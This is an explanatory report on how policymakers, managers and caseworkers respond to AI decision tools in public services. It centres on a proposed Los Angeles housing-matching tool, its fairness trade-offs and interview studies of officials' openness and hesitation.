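# How policymakers and public managers respond to AI decision tools in public services

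## What are AI decision tools, and who in government decides whether to use them?

An AI decision tool is software that learns from data or generates text, and that officials use to inform or make decisions. Governments have introduced such tools in child protection, tax administration, asylum, homeless services and hiring. Most of the tools that researchers have studied leave the final decision to a person, so officials' attitudes matter both when they decide whether to adopt a tool and when they decide how seriously to take its output. Researchers have examined both, mostly through interviews with officials and less often through surveys and experiments. Their findings are easy to misread without knowing what sort of tool an official had in mind and how much power that official had over it.

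### Three kinds of tool

A predictive tool uses past records to estimate an outcome or risk for a person or case. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used one since August 2016 to help decide which reports of suspected child abuse or neglect to investigate. *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), from the county's Department of Human Services, describes the process. When a report comes in, the call screening unit checks the names against the county's records, adds any relevant people who are missing, and generates a risk score. The score estimates how likely a child is to come to harm within two years, according to the department's page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. Call screeners and their supervisors weigh the score alongside their own experience and decide whether to open an investigation, offer services or do something less intrusive.

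A matching tool goes further and proposes how to allocate something scarce. Switzerland's State Secretariat for Migration tried one called GeoMatch to allocate places for refugees across the country's 26 cantons. Each canton takes asylum cases roughly in proportion to its population, and the secretariat must also keep several nationalities balanced across cantons, so it cannot send everyone where jobs are plentiful. For each canton, GeoMatch predicts the share of the next three years that a refugee would spend in work, using a few facts such as age, nationality, native language and marital status. It averages the predictions over the adults in a family. An optimisation step then picks the canton that adds most to total predicted employment without breaking the quotas or using up places that later arrivals will probably need more. A placement officer sees one recommended canton and can accept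 or override it.

In *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial*, Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2026) compared GeoMatch's recommendations with random draws under identical quotas, for about 2,000 cases between 2020 and 2023. The comparison group spent 22.3 per cent of their first three years in work, and the GeoMatch group spent 2.2 percentage points more. The confidence interval for this gain extends almost to zero. The gain was larger, at 3.9 points, for people placed in 2022 and 2023, after the worst of the pandemic.

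Generative AI produces text or other content on request. The British government's Humphrey package for civil servants includes Redbox, a generative program for preparing briefings, according to London Daily's *UK Government Introduces 'Humphrey' AI Tools to Enhance Civil Service Efficiency*. Redbox influences decisions less directly than a tool that ranks people, through what a briefing includes and leaves out, which makes it harder to separate drafting from deciding.

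Newer products make it even harder to say what counts as an AI decision tool. The US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service, is piloting an "agentic" tool, which carries out a series of steps instead of answering one request at a time. It helps staff with rote tasks once a possible fraud case has come up, according to FedScoop's *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases* (2026). The US health department has planned a pilot for heavy users of AI, partly to learn what it would need to deploy more sophisticated AI across the department, as Kelley (2026) reported in *HHS plans AI pilot for employees who need more than chatbots*.

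Officials also have some say over what counts as an AI decision tool. California's agencies report each year on their "high-risk" decision systems. They reported none in 2025 and six in 2026, including some they had failed to report the year before (Johnson, 2026, *California admits using high-risk AI*). Any count of agencies using AI depends on classifications like these.

### Who can start, stop or ignore a tool

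A policymaker is anyone, elected or not, who sets the rules of a public service or directly advises on them. Policymakers almost never use an AI tool's score to decide a case themselves. Some elected policymakers vote on individual purchases. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities and found that some cities put every procurement contract before the city council, while others could buy without any legislation. Appointed policymakers can influence many agencies at once. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the US government's central personnel agency, issued a memo on AI in federal hiring. The memo advised that using AI to support the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the category that calls for extra risk management, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts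 to clear path for more AI use* (2026). Such advice makes it easier for every agency it covers to adopt AI. Policymakers can also block tools, and some US states have held back risk scores in child welfare over worries about built-in bias.

Public managers run an organisation or a unit of it, and they usually have to approve a tool before it is used in daily work. The Swiss secretariat's board authorised the refugee trial. The secretariat also decided which facts about a refugee the model could use and chose employment as the outcome to maximise. Another agency might have chosen differently, for example by maximising refugees' own preferences, which Swiss placement rules mostly disregard. Managers can also end a project. Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Up Public Sector AI*, heard of an agency that built a risk score for child maltreatment reports but never deployed it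 because a director objected.

In-house developers build or evaluate tools. They have the most influence early on, over questions such as which outcome to predict, but they cannot put a tool into service without a director's approval, as that unused risk score shows. Many governments have no such staff. Five of the seven cities that Johnson, Silva and colleagues studied had no capacity to build AI themselves. In those places, a vendor makes the design choices, and procurement and IT staff, whose powers vary a lot, must check them. Some cities require IT review and let IT staff refuse a purchase, while others treat the review as optional advice, so IT staff may never hear of the purchase.

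Frontline workers, such as caseworkers, deal directly with the people a service is for. They can seldom stop the purchase of a tool, but they have plenty of room to ignore it. Sociologists have found that officials may defer to a score, correct it with local knowledge, consult it only as a formality, or delay using it. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, read transcripts of caseworkers' meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, soon after the county introduced a risk score from 1 to 20. They found no principled resistance. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and passed over those in the middle. When a score disagreed with their own view, they attributed the difference to the tool giving heavy weight to family history and not accounting for context.

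Frontline workers and other junior staff can also introduce AI tools. Many cities let employees use a government purchasing card at their own discretion for purchases below a set amount, and a free or cheap service such as ChatGPT falls under the limit. In one of the cities that Johnson and colleagues visited, an IT director reported knowing little about what departments bought this way. Another city sent anything involving a company, including donations, through central review.

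### Adoption and reliance

Because so many people are involved, the statement that a government "has adopted AI" could mean several things. In *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, an interview study covering journalism, law, medicine and the public sector, Yu and Talwalkar (2025) distinguish organisational adoption, individual adoption and reliance. Organisational adoption is an organisation's choice to buy or build a tool and put it into use. Individual adoption (their term is "decision-maker adoption") is a decision-maker's voluntary choice to consult an available tool regularly, which the study traces to four factors. Reliance is the rate at which people who consult a tool replace their initial judgement with its output, so on this account it presupposes individual adoption.

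A hypothetical county runs a fund for tenants who are behind on their rent. The housing director buys a tool that scores each application for the risk of eviction, and the IT department installs it so that the score appears in a tab of every electronic file. The county's twelve caseworkers, who know the landlords and read the letters, try the tab for a week and then stop using it. The county has adopted the tool but none of its caseworkers have, so there is no reliance on it to measure.

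A year later the director makes the tab compulsory. The caseworkers now open it for all 1,000 applications, but only after they have made up their minds, and they change two decisions to fit the score. The director can truthfully tell the county council that staff consult AI on every application. But this is not individual adoption in Yu and Talwalkar's sense, because staff are required to consult it, and they replace their own judgement with the score in 0.2 per cent of cases.

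Douglas County came fairly close to this. The transcripts covered 207 maltreatment reports, and the score was available to the team for only some of them. Eiermann and colleagues identified just two instances in which caseworkers changed a decision because of a high score.

Reliance is hard to observe in real agencies because a researcher has to know what the official thought before seeing the tool's output. Published figures often measure agreement instead. Allegheny County's tool once flagged certain referrals for investigation by default, though staff could decline. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that staff accepted this default in 61 per cent of flagged referrals between December 2016 and November 2018. Some of those referrals would surely have been investigated anyway. If a screener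 independently reaches the same conclusion as a tool in 61 cases out of 100 and never changes their mind in the other 39, the agreement rate is 61 per cent even though the screener never relied on the tool.

The figure from the Swiss trial was much higher, with placement officers following the displayed recommendation 97 per cent of the time. It is even less informative about attitudes to AI, because Bansak and colleagues deliberately kept the officers from knowing which recommendations came from GeoMatch and which from the random draw. The officers were complying with a placement system, much as they had before.

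A tool can also be useful when reliance on it is low, so measuring reliance alone can miss its benefits. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran an experiment on 4,681 cases in a US child protection agency, where teams of about five workers decide which reports to investigate. For a random set of families, teams could look up a score predicting removal to foster care, and they chose to do so in at least 73 per cent of decisions. They did not investigate more of the high-scoring children, but hospital admissions for injury fell by 21 per cent relative to the comparison group. Notes from the meetings suggest that this may be because workers, with the family's history condensed into a number, spent more of the discussion on the current allegation and on what had changed at home.

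Yu and Talwalkar describe a sequence in which an organisation provides a tool and individuals then decide whether to consult it. This sequence fits scores and matching systems well but generative AI less well, because employees can adopt a free chatbot at work before the organisation has decided anything. Managers may then be writing rules for a practice that already exists.

### Openness, hesitation and the turn to decision-makers

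Much of the research on policymakers concerns tools that their agencies do not yet have, so researchers can record only what people say about the tools, not whether they adopt or rely on them. Openness is a stated willingness to consider or try a tool, short of a commitment to adopt it. Hesitation is a stated doubt or condition that holds back support, short of refusal. A person can express both at once, so they are not opposite ends of one scale. For example, a director might welcome a pilot provided that caseworkers keep the final decision.

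Being open to an AI tool also means different things depending on a person's job. A policymaker is considering whether an organisation should adopt a tool that other people will have to live with, while a caseworker is considering using it in their own daily work. It would be a mistake to treat their answers as responses to the same question.

Until recently, researchers mostly asked caseworkers about AI decision tools, though they also asked people subject to the tools' use, such as families under investigation or people without housing. They learned a good deal about how tools go wrong in use, but these groups can say little about why a tool was chosen because they encounter it after someone else has chosen it. Kawakami and colleagues therefore set out to "study up", a phrase they take from the anthropologist Laura Nader, who in 1972 urged anthropologists to examine powerful institutions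 and how their practices shape everyday life. In public services, this means interviewing the directors and managers who can advance or halt a tool.

*Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues, 2025) gives a more practical reason for turning to policymakers. A small group of them can "discourage or catalyze" a tool across a whole system, and their objections are easier to act on before anyone builds the tool than afterwards.

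Powerful people are harder to reach, however. Many of the cities that Johnson, Silva and colleagues approached required employees to get permission before speaking to researchers, and one participant's department was wary of studies led by anyone it did not know. The officials in these studies are therefore often those whom a colleague or trusted contact introduced.

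## How did homelessness policymakers in Los Angeles respond to a proposed housing-matching tool?

In January 2024, more than 75,000 people were homeless in Los Angeles. The area had 22,266 units of permanent housing for them, and most already had tenants. Johnston and colleagues interviewed 13 policymakers who influence the rules about who gets the next free unit. They asked the policymakers what they thought of using AI for these decisions, both before and after showing them what an AI matching tool might achieve. Most began with mixed feelings and ended up in favour or leaning that way, though most also wanted people to stay involved in every match.

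### How Los Angeles has matched people to homes

Since 2012 the US housing department has required communities that take its homelessness funding to assess people in a standard way and prioritize the most vulnerable. Los Angeles chose a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool), from the consultancy OrgCode. Its 35 questions cover a person's housing history, risks, daily functioning and wellness. Points for the answers add up to a total between 0 and 17, with higher scores meaning greater vulnerability.

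Many communities then applied cut-offs that OrgCode recommended. People who scored 8 or more had priority for permanent supportive housing, an affordable home with case management. Those who scored 4 to 7 were candidates for rapid rehousing, a short-term rent subsidy. Anyone below 4 qualified only for services, such as a day shelter or childcare.

The VI-SPDAT is not an AI decision tool, because its points do not come from data about what later happened to people. A team led from the University of Southern California's Center for AI in Society (USC CAIS) compared past scores with later jail stays, hospitalisations, psychiatric holds and deaths. According to USC CAIS's *CESTTRR Final Report 2023* (2023), the score was not much better than a random guess at predicting who would suffer these events. Black and Latinx clients also tended to score lower than White clients even when they were more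 likely to come to harm. The team surveyed 45 frontline workers in 2020, and only 13 per cent thought the questionnaire worked very well for White clients and 6 per cent for Black clients.

The cut-offs were also flawed because they relied on a score that may show that a person is in danger, but not which kind of housing would keep them off the street, and that doesn't account for how many homes are free. OrgCode has repeatedly said that it never intended the VI-SPDAT to be used to match people to housing. In December 2020, it advised communities to phase out the questionnaire.

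In practice, people made the matches. Each of the county's eight service planning areas used to have a few matchers who considered the score, what the caseworker knew, and the rules attached to each unit, which might be reserved by a funder for veterans or people with HIV. The Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority (LAHSA), a joint agency of the city and the county, later stopped ranking people by score and treated the score as one condition of eligibility. Officials already described the old use of triage scores as past practice when they approved the *CES Permanent Supportive Housing Prioritization and Matching Guidance* (2023) in June 2023. In July 2024, LAHSA took over matching to supportive housing from the eight areas.

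USC CAIS had meanwhile worked with service providers and people who had been homeless on a 19-question replacement questionnaire. It improved a measure of accuracy by 11 per cent and cut the measured racial bias from 5.9 to 0.7 per cent for Black clients and from 3.2 to 0.2 per cent for Latinx clients. But the team stressed that the new questionnaire, like the old one, measured vulnerability and could not match anyone to a home. They left optimised matching and a proof of concept for future work.

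### How the proposed tool works

*Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (Tang, Koçyiğit and colleagues, 2023) develops that idea most fully. Its tool assigns each client to a queue for one type of housing, or to no queue, to get as many people as possible out of homelessness with the homes available. Eric Rice and Phebe Vayanos co-wrote the paper and also worked on the interview study.

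The tool first estimates each client's chance of success under four options: no housing, rapid rehousing, and two forms of supportive housing. A client counts as a success if the region's client database shows no return to an emergency shelter, a "safe haven" or street outreach within two years. Tang and colleagues used the records of 63,764 people assessed in Los Angeles from 2015 to 2019, training the tool on those assessed up to the end of 2017 and testing it on the rest.

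Nobody can observe how the same person would have fared under all four options, so the tool compares people with similar records who received different options. This comparison is valid only if the records include everything that influenced both the case manager's choice and the client's outcome. Tang and colleagues think this assumption is probably reasonable because the VI-SPDAT covers vulnerability broadly and case managers used it to set priorities.

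The next step is to share out the homes. Let xᵢ be what the records contain about client i, and let t be one of the options. Then mₜ(xᵢ) is the client's estimated chance of success under option t, πₜ(xᵢ) is the probability that the policy assigns option t to that client, and bₜ is the number of places of type t per client. With n clients, the problem is to

maximise (1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ πₜ(xᵢ) mₜ(xᵢ)

subject to (1/n) Σᵢ πₜ(xᵢ) ≤ bₜ for every option t,

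where each client's probabilities add up to 1. In words, the policy should make the average chance of success as high as it can without promising more homes than exist. The limits are tight. Los Angeles had enough rapid rehousing for 14.2 per cent of clients and enough of the two forms of supportive housing for 4.1 and 4.6 per cent, so about three-quarters of clients would get no housing under any policy.

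Solving this problem gives each type of housing a number, μₜ, which represents the success that other clients lose when one client takes a place. The tool assigns each client to the option with the largest value of mₜ(x) − μₜ, where mₜ(x) is the client's estimated chance of success with that option. If too many people would end up in the queue for one type of housing, its μₜ has to be higher.

Suppose we subtract 10 percentage points from a client's chance of success with a rent subsidy, 25 from the chance with supportive housing, and nothing from the chance with no housing. The table shows these chances for three invented clients, before and after the subtraction.

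| Client | No housing | Rent subsidy | Supportive housing | Assigned to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30, leaving 30 | 50, leaving 40 | 70, leaving 45 | Supportive housing |
| Ben | 60, leaving 60 | 75, leaving 65 | 80, leaving 55 | Rent subsidy |
| Carla | 85, leaving 85 | 90, leaving 80 | 92, leaving 67 | No housing |

Ben would do slightly better in supportive housing, but his extra 5 points do not justify giving him a place that could do more for someone like Ana. The tool assigns housing based on how much it would help a person, whereas the VI-SPDAT cut-offs are based only on how badly off the person is. This could be harsh on a fourth client whose chance was 10 per cent without housing and 20 per cent with the best housing available, because this person would get nothing. Tang and colleagues checked for this problem and found that in the Los Angeles data the most vulnerable people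 also tended to gain most from housing, so the tool gave them priority.

Each queue is then first come, first served, so a free unit goes to the person at the front of the queue for that type. Clients with identical records join the same queue, which makes a decision easier to justify. A client or caseworker could also, in principle, find out the client's place in line.

### Allocation parity and outcome parity

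Tang and colleagues can also add one of two fairness rules to the problem. Allocation parity means different groups receive each type of housing at equal rates. It requires πₜ(g) − πₜ(h) ≤ δ for every pair of groups g and h, where πₜ(g) is the share of group g that gets option t and δ is a small permitted gap. Outcome parity means different groups leave homelessness at equal rates. It requires Y(g) − Y(h) ≤ δ, where Y(g) is the average chance of success in group g once the policy has assigned everyone.

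These two kinds of fairness conflict whenever one group starts out worse off. For example, suppose there are 40 supportive homes for two groups of 100 people each. In group A, 40 per cent of people would leave homelessness without one of these homes, and 90 per cent would with one. In group B, the figures are 30 and 80 per cent. A home therefore raises the chance of leaving homelessness by 50 percentage points in both groups.

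| Rule | Homes for A | Homes for B | Exits in A | Exits in B | Total exits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation parity | 20 | 20 | 50 | 40 | 90 |
| Outcome parity | 10 | 30 | 45 | 45 | 90 |

If both groups receive equal shares of housing, group B has ten fewer exits from homelessness than group A. Closing that gap requires giving group B three times as many homes as group A. Both allocations produce the same total number of exits, so somebody has to choose between them on grounds other than efficiency.

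To equalise allocation, the tool makes it easier or harder for each racial group to be matched with housing. To equalise outcomes, it gives extra weight to the estimated success of a group that is doing worse. Both methods use the client's race as an input.

Policymakers already had evidence that equal access to housing had not produced equal results. In 2018, a committee of the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority (LAHSA) reported that Black residents made up 9 per cent of the county's population but 40 per cent of its homeless population. Black clients received supportive housing at rates equal to or higher than other groups, but they returned to homelessness much more often.

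The conflict may be milder in practice than in the invented example. In a later revision of their paper, Tang and colleagues tested weaker rules, under which minority groups must do at least as well as White clients. One version of the tool satisfied the weaker rules for both supportive housing and outcomes, and neither rule lowered overall success by more than a few hundredths of a percentage point. They warn that this may not hold elsewhere.

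### The gain that participants saw

The 13 policymakers saw charts comparing the historical matches with two versions of the tool, one for each kind of parity. Both versions were projected to produce about 2 per cent more exits from homelessness, or 300 more clients. In a later revision, Tang and colleagues estimate a larger gain, with a success rate of 59.5 per cent under the historical matches and 62.5 per cent under the tool, or roughly 500 more exits a year.

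With so few homes, no matching policy could achieve much larger gains. In the same revision, the success rate would be 54.3 per cent if nobody received housing. The historical matches added about five points, and the tool would add another three by giving the same housing to different people. Even a policy with perfect knowledge of who would arrive and how each would fare would reach only 63.5 per cent.

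Los Angeles has not tried the tool on real clients. The projected gain relies on a second set of statistical models to estimate outcomes for people whom the tool would have treated differently. Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that the projection also assumes staff follow the tool's recommendations faithfully. Caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, hardly ever changed a decision because of a risk score, and if matchers in Los Angeles behaved the same way, the tool would produce almost none of the gain.

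### Answers before and after

The interviews lasted 60 to 75 minutes. Ten of the participants had advisory roles and three represented leading service providers. Four had worked as matchers or caseworkers, and two had been homeless. The interviewer asked each participant near the start and again at the end whether using AI for housing decisions would lead to mostly positive change, mostly negative change or a mix.

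| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 2 | 5 |
| Mixed, leaning positive | 4 | 5 |
| Mixed | 6 | 2 |
| Negative | 1 | 1 |

Johnston and colleagues write that four people became more positive, but their table shows five. Three (P4, P7 and P10, in the study's labels) went from mixed to positive. The other two (P8 and P11) stayed mixed but began to lean positive, and nobody became more negative.

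The shift was modest, and it came right after a presentation of the tool's benefits. Two of the five changes were within the mixed category. Seven participants still gave a mixed answer at the end, meaning they expected some harm as well as benefits.

Participants who had thought about using AI for matching before the interview were less positive than those who had not, a pattern Johnston and colleagues do not discuss. None of the six who had considered it gave a positive answer at either point, while five of the other seven were positive by the end. In so small a group, this could be chance. But people who have thought about an idea for longer may also have found more of its problems, in which case newcomers' enthusiasm might fade as they learn more. Everyday use of AI was a poorer guide to participants' views. Of the three who did not use AI, two ended up positive and the third was the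 only opponent.

### What made them open

Participants talked mainly about the staff. Caseworkers and matchers in Los Angeles are overworked, and many leave. Seven participants thought AI could take over some of the tedious work. One said it might make matchers less stressed and help them value what they do. Another accepted that AI might replace some jobs, but said the system struggled to fill them.

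Participants also hoped that AI would reduce human bias. They said a client's prospects depend partly on luck, because some caseworkers are better than others and new ones may have little training in giving the questionnaire. A tool that treats identical records the same way would remove some of that luck. But ten of the 13 participants wanted people to stay involved, with the tool as one more thing for a matcher to consider.

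Much of the participants' enthusiasm was for tools other than the proposed one. Four participants wanted help working out which housing a client was eligible for, which is laborious because every funder sets its own conditions. One of them imagined an alert for caseworkers when a client's required forms were missing. Another participant suggested filling in parts of the questionnaire from records that staff could verify. None of these tools would choose between clients, so a policymaker could want all of them, and be described as "open to AI", while still having doubts about automated matching.

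### What made them hesitate

The most common worry was the quality of the data. Participants called the records in the client database "horrible", "messy" and "really crappy". Case managers forget to update them, and standards vary between agencies. Some answers to the VI-SPDAT questionnaire are probably exaggerated, because clients know that a high score can lead to housing and caseworkers want their clients housed. Six participants raised the questionnaire's racial bias and feared that AI would learn it.

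Some of these complaints challenged a central assumption of the tool's method, although the interviewer had not explained its technical assumptions. One participant pointed out that the database may record that a client has a disability and a chronic illness without recording which ones. One client might have a prosthetic leg and asthma, while another might have schizophrenia and a serious lung disease. A caseworker would know the difference and might choose different housing for each. The tool would treat the two clients as similar. It would also misjudge how much each type of housing helps, because it would attribute differences in outcomes to the housing when the illness caused them. Tang and colleagues had to assume that this did not happen.

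The outcome data are just as weak. One participant said staff connect someone to housing, tick a box, and seldom learn whether it was a good placement. Tang and colleagues rely on these data when they count anyone with no recorded return to homelessness as a success. A person who left the county, or who slept outside without meeting an outreach worker, could therefore count as a success. If this happens more often after some types of housing than others, the tool will recommend the wrong ones.

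Other people never get into the data. One participant said Hispanic people receive less street outreach than their share of the homeless population would suggest. Allocation parity and outcome parity apply only to people in the database, so neither would help someone outreach workers never reached. Another participant worried that clients of agencies that keep poor records might lose out if a tool relied on those records.

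Johnston and colleagues recommend common data standards, regular audits and follow-up of clients for more than two years. They also suggest that researchers build trial versions of AI tools to show policymakers why good records are worth paying for. This is sensible but may be circular, since the trial versions would have to learn from the existing records.

Only one participant opposed AI matching outright, both before and after. This person objected that a computer would sever "something that is supposed to be a human connection", a problem that better data would not fix. A milder objection was that matching involves work no tool can do. For instance, when one service planning area runs out of supportive housing, its staff have to beg the others for units.

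Another participant worried that caseworkers, who make judgements quickly when tired and under stress, may assume that a guideline reflects knowledge they lack, so that the tool's advice becomes "a suggestion or a preference that becomes a rule". This worry complicates the wish to keep people involved. Their involvement is a formality if they always follow the tool, but if they often override it, the estimate of 300 extra exits is no longer sound. The true figure could be lower, or it could be higher if caseworkers know things that the records leave out. Johnston and colleagues say that nobody yet knows which.

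Matching is also more political than the tool allows for. Two participants said that politicians sometimes intervene in individual cases. One explained that "if a politician calls you and says this has to happen," staff have to do it, whatever the client's score. Several others mentioned that undocumented people cannot get supportive housing. A client's options also depend on which of the eight areas they are in, because some areas build no housing.

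Finally, the tool treats all homes of a given type as the same, but participants knew that these homes differ. Some older supportive units are in poorly served neighbourhoods, and some rent subsidies last much longer than others. A shared shelter may remind a former prisoner of jail. Clients care about these differences and can refuse an offer, so a match that is optimal in theory may never take place.

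### Disagreement over fairness and the queue

Five participants said they valued the gains in racial equity shown on the slides, but the group did not agree on which kind of parity the tool should pursue. One preferred allocation parity because the historical data might distort the estimates behind outcome parity. This person asked what the tool would learn about Latino or Asian clients if Los Angeles had mostly given housing to White and Black clients in the past. Another participant argued that allocation parity's equal rates are the wrong target because not everyone needs supportive housing.

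Both have a point. The first person doubts that the tool can measure what outcome parity requires, while the second doubts that allocation parity is fair even if the tool can measure it perfectly. More research could reduce the first doubt, but the second is a disagreement about what housing is for. Developers have to build one rule or the other, even though they cannot resolve that disagreement for the policymakers.

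The proposed tool could let clients see their place in the queue and how long they would probably wait. Participants also disagreed about this, and some had mixed feelings. Staff currently withhold some information about matching, partly to manage clients' expectations and partly to stop people from gaming the system. One participant was unsure about the change as a policymaker but said they would want the information if they were homeless.

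Others thought that telling clients their estimated wait could do harm. If the estimate was wrong, clients would lose trust in the people who gave it to them. Someone who learned that the wait was ten years might stop dealing with the government altogether. Someone near the front of the queue might stop seeing their mental health worker, assuming that housing would soon solve everything. One participant compared the queue to the one at a deli, where customers can also get an estimated wait, but noted that housing has "much higher stakes than a sandwich".

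Some participants also doubted that the system could produce a reliable estimate, which would depend on when units became free, which clients had their papers in order and who would turn down an offer. Some thought it would be better to give the estimate to caseworkers rather than clients. That would limit the damage from a wrong estimate but make the queue less transparent than intended.

### What happened to the system and its agency

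Los Angeles has changed its questionnaire since the interviews. An April 2026 notice for the *Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool (LA HAT) Training* describes a 19-question assessment for adults that replaces the VI-SPDAT. Its stated purpose is to assess a person's vulnerability to adverse events, to help staff connect them with suitable services and housing. This part of the reform improves how need is measured. Tang and colleagues' tool would also have changed who gets which home, but they report only tests on past records and no deployment.

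LAist, a local news outlet, reports that LAHSA introduced a live database of shelter beds and planned to use it to match unsheltered people with free beds automatically. Staff had previously tracked beds on several spreadsheets. This matching is simpler because a shelter bed is a much smaller commitment than a permanent home, and finding an empty one does not require a prediction about the client's next two years.

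LAHSA has lost most of its power. On 1 July 2026, Los Angeles County took back control of its homelessness spending after audits found that the agency had failed to oversee the money properly (Gerda, 2026, *LA County takes control of its homeless spending from LAHSA*). Later that month, LAHSA approved a budget of $496 million, just before its annual count showed a rise in homelessness (Barajas, 2026, *$496M homeless services budget gets green light*).

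In September LAHSA's board voted not to apply to continue as the region's lead agency, a role it had held for decades. *LAHSA Declines to Continue in Key Roles for LA Region* (2026) lists the city and the county among those seeking to take over. At the time, the Trump administration and local leaders were accusing the agency of mismanagement (Schrank, 2026, *LA regional homeless authority bows out of federal roles*). On 24 September a federal appeals court ruled in a dispute between LAHSA and the federal government. The ruling was expected to keep the agency in the lead role for 2026 and preserve its access to federal funds (*LAHSA to Remain as Lead Agency for LA Continuum of Care*, 2026).

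The handover to the county still went ahead. In October the county won the job of running the annual homeless count (Schrank, 2026, *LA County to take over homeless count from LA Homeless Services Authority*). It will also replace LAHSA as lead applicant for federal homelessness money (KFI AM 640, 2026, *LA County to Replace LAHSA as Lead Applicant for Homeless Federal Dollars*). On 26 October the members of the regional homelessness body voted to give the county the two remaining administrative roles, one of which was data management (*LA Region Homeless Entity Awards LA County as Data Lead*, 2026).

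A matching tool would need those data, and anyone proposing one would now have to persuade the county. Johnston and colleagues had chosen the 13 participants for their influence over LAHSA.

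## What happens inside an agency when an AI tool is proposed?

The policymakers in Los Angeles judged a tool that nobody had yet offered their agency. Once an agency is considering an actual tool, managers, developers, caseworkers, lawyers and suppliers all have some influence over what happens next, and they often disagree. Kawakami and colleagues asked 16 people in three US public agencies how they make decisions about such tools. The participants described arguments between colleagues, pressure from courts and suppliers, and very little contact with the people the tools would affect.

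### Who took part

Kawakami and colleagues found 19 state, county and city agencies that were considering AI tools in human services, were using them, or had given them up. They wrote to leaders at each agency. Four agencies answered and three took part. Contacts at these agencies then introduced the researchers to colleagues. The participants were six agency leaders (directors and managers), six research and development staff, two frontline leaders who work more closely with caseworkers, and two frontline workers. The frontline staff came from a single agency, where they had piloted AI tools or discussed them with developers.

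Sessions lasted 90 minutes. Leaders and developers first described past decisions about AI. Everyone then added notes to an online board about what should guide such decisions in future. This exercise brought out problems that direct questions had not. For instance, participants who wanted the public to have more say went on to explain why their agency gave it so little. They had seldom mentioned these reasons when describing current practice. The researchers labelled passages of the transcripts with 506 codes and grouped these in stages into three themes: relations within the agency, with powerful institutions above it, and with communities below it.

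Most participants wanted their agency to use more AI, and Kawakami and colleagues suspect the three agencies were ahead of others in thinking about it. The study is therefore a better guide to the problems willing agencies face than to why other agencies never start.

### A director's veto

One manager explained why a director had blocked the team's risk score for child maltreatment reports. The director belonged to a minority, had been a teenage parent, and had once dealt with child services as a parent. The director assumed the tool would not have helped the director's family. The manager thought it probably would have, because the family would have counted as "extremely low risk".

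Part of this dispute was factual, and the team could have tested it by scoring the records of similar families and showing the director the results. But a low score for one family would not have shown whether the tool treated young minority parents fairly as a group, and the director may also have disliked the idea of scoring families at all. Kawakami and colleagues heard the story from the manager, who disagreed with the director, so the director's full reasons are unknown.

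Several leaders and developers said winning over other leaders was one of their biggest problems. Different leaders of the same agency had held opposite views over the years, so a tool's prospects could depend on who was in charge when it was ready. Describing an agency as open or hesitant is therefore risky, because the description may fit only the current director.

Some technical staff also had doubts. One researcher had objected for years that colleagues chose to predict outcomes that mattered to the agency, such as federal targets, rather than outcomes that mattered to the people it served. Colleagues were tired of hearing the complaint that "this seems to be all about us". The objection was at least as specific as the director's, but the researcher had no veto, and it seems to have changed little.

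### How leaders explained frontline doubts

Leaders and developers said that doubts about AI were most common among frontline workers, and mostly attributed these doubts to poor understanding. One leader said it was hard to persuade "non-data people" that the tools had merit. One developer thought that workers had got the idea from the media that algorithms are all-knowing, and that they feared for their jobs. This developer had told them many times that the score would only inform their decisions, but the fear remained. Another developer hoped to change workers' minds by testing human decisions for accuracy and fairness in the same way as AI tools, so that workers would see their own decision-making as a kind of algorithm.

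The frontline staff gave different reasons. A worker who had piloted a tool was frustrated to hear people say that using it only meant pushing a button. The tool needed consistent data, which somebody had to enter and check, and each small extra task added to a "death by a 1,000 cuts". Agencies also differ in what they record, so some of their files may lack facts that a statewide model relies on.

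A developer at another agency backed this up. A researcher there had warned that a new tool would create extra work for caseworkers. The obvious remedy was to fill in the necessary fields automatically, but the developers couldn't because they did not control the data-entry system.

Pilots gave workers little chance to raise problems with a tool. Agencies asked frontline leaders whether a model's most heavily weighted variables made sense, and they asked frontline workers to try a tool late in its development. One worker saw colleagues run a tool without really judging it, which a developer could easily mistake for approval. The colleagues may have been short of time, unsure what feedback the developers wanted, or afraid of insulting them. Frontline staff wanted a say much earlier, in what a tool should predict and whether they would be free to disagree with it.

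### What British social workers said

A handful of frontline staff from one agency are too few to refute their leaders, but a UK study offers a further test. For *Reimagining AI in Social Work*, Wassall, Ashurst and colleagues (2024) interviewed 13 people for an hour each in February and March 2023. Five were frontline practitioners, five worked in policy or senior management, and three were academics. Nine accepted a personal invitation from the head of policy at the British Association of Social Workers, and four answered an advertisement in its bulletin.

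All 13 opposed using algorithms to support decisions about people's care. They argued that social workers learn things on home visits that never reach the file, and that families' circumstances and cultures vary too much for a single approach. One thought such tools were aimed at the wrong decisions. Major decisions, such as whether to open a child protection investigation, already involve a manager, the health service and the police. This person had more trouble with small, everyday decisions.

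Ignorance of AI does not seem to explain this opposition. The academics knew the most about AI, followed by the people in policy, and both groups also rejected these tools. Participants did support some other uses of AI. Six suggested using it to find suitable support services, which can take a long time. One gave the example of finding a service that counsels 11-year-old boys affected by domestic abuse and accepts referrals from the right borough. Others wanted help sorting enquiries or analysing why some older people settle well after a move and others do not. Participants disagreed about automatic transcription. One practitioner thought it would save hours of work every week, while another feared that families would stop making the casual remarks that often turn out to matter.

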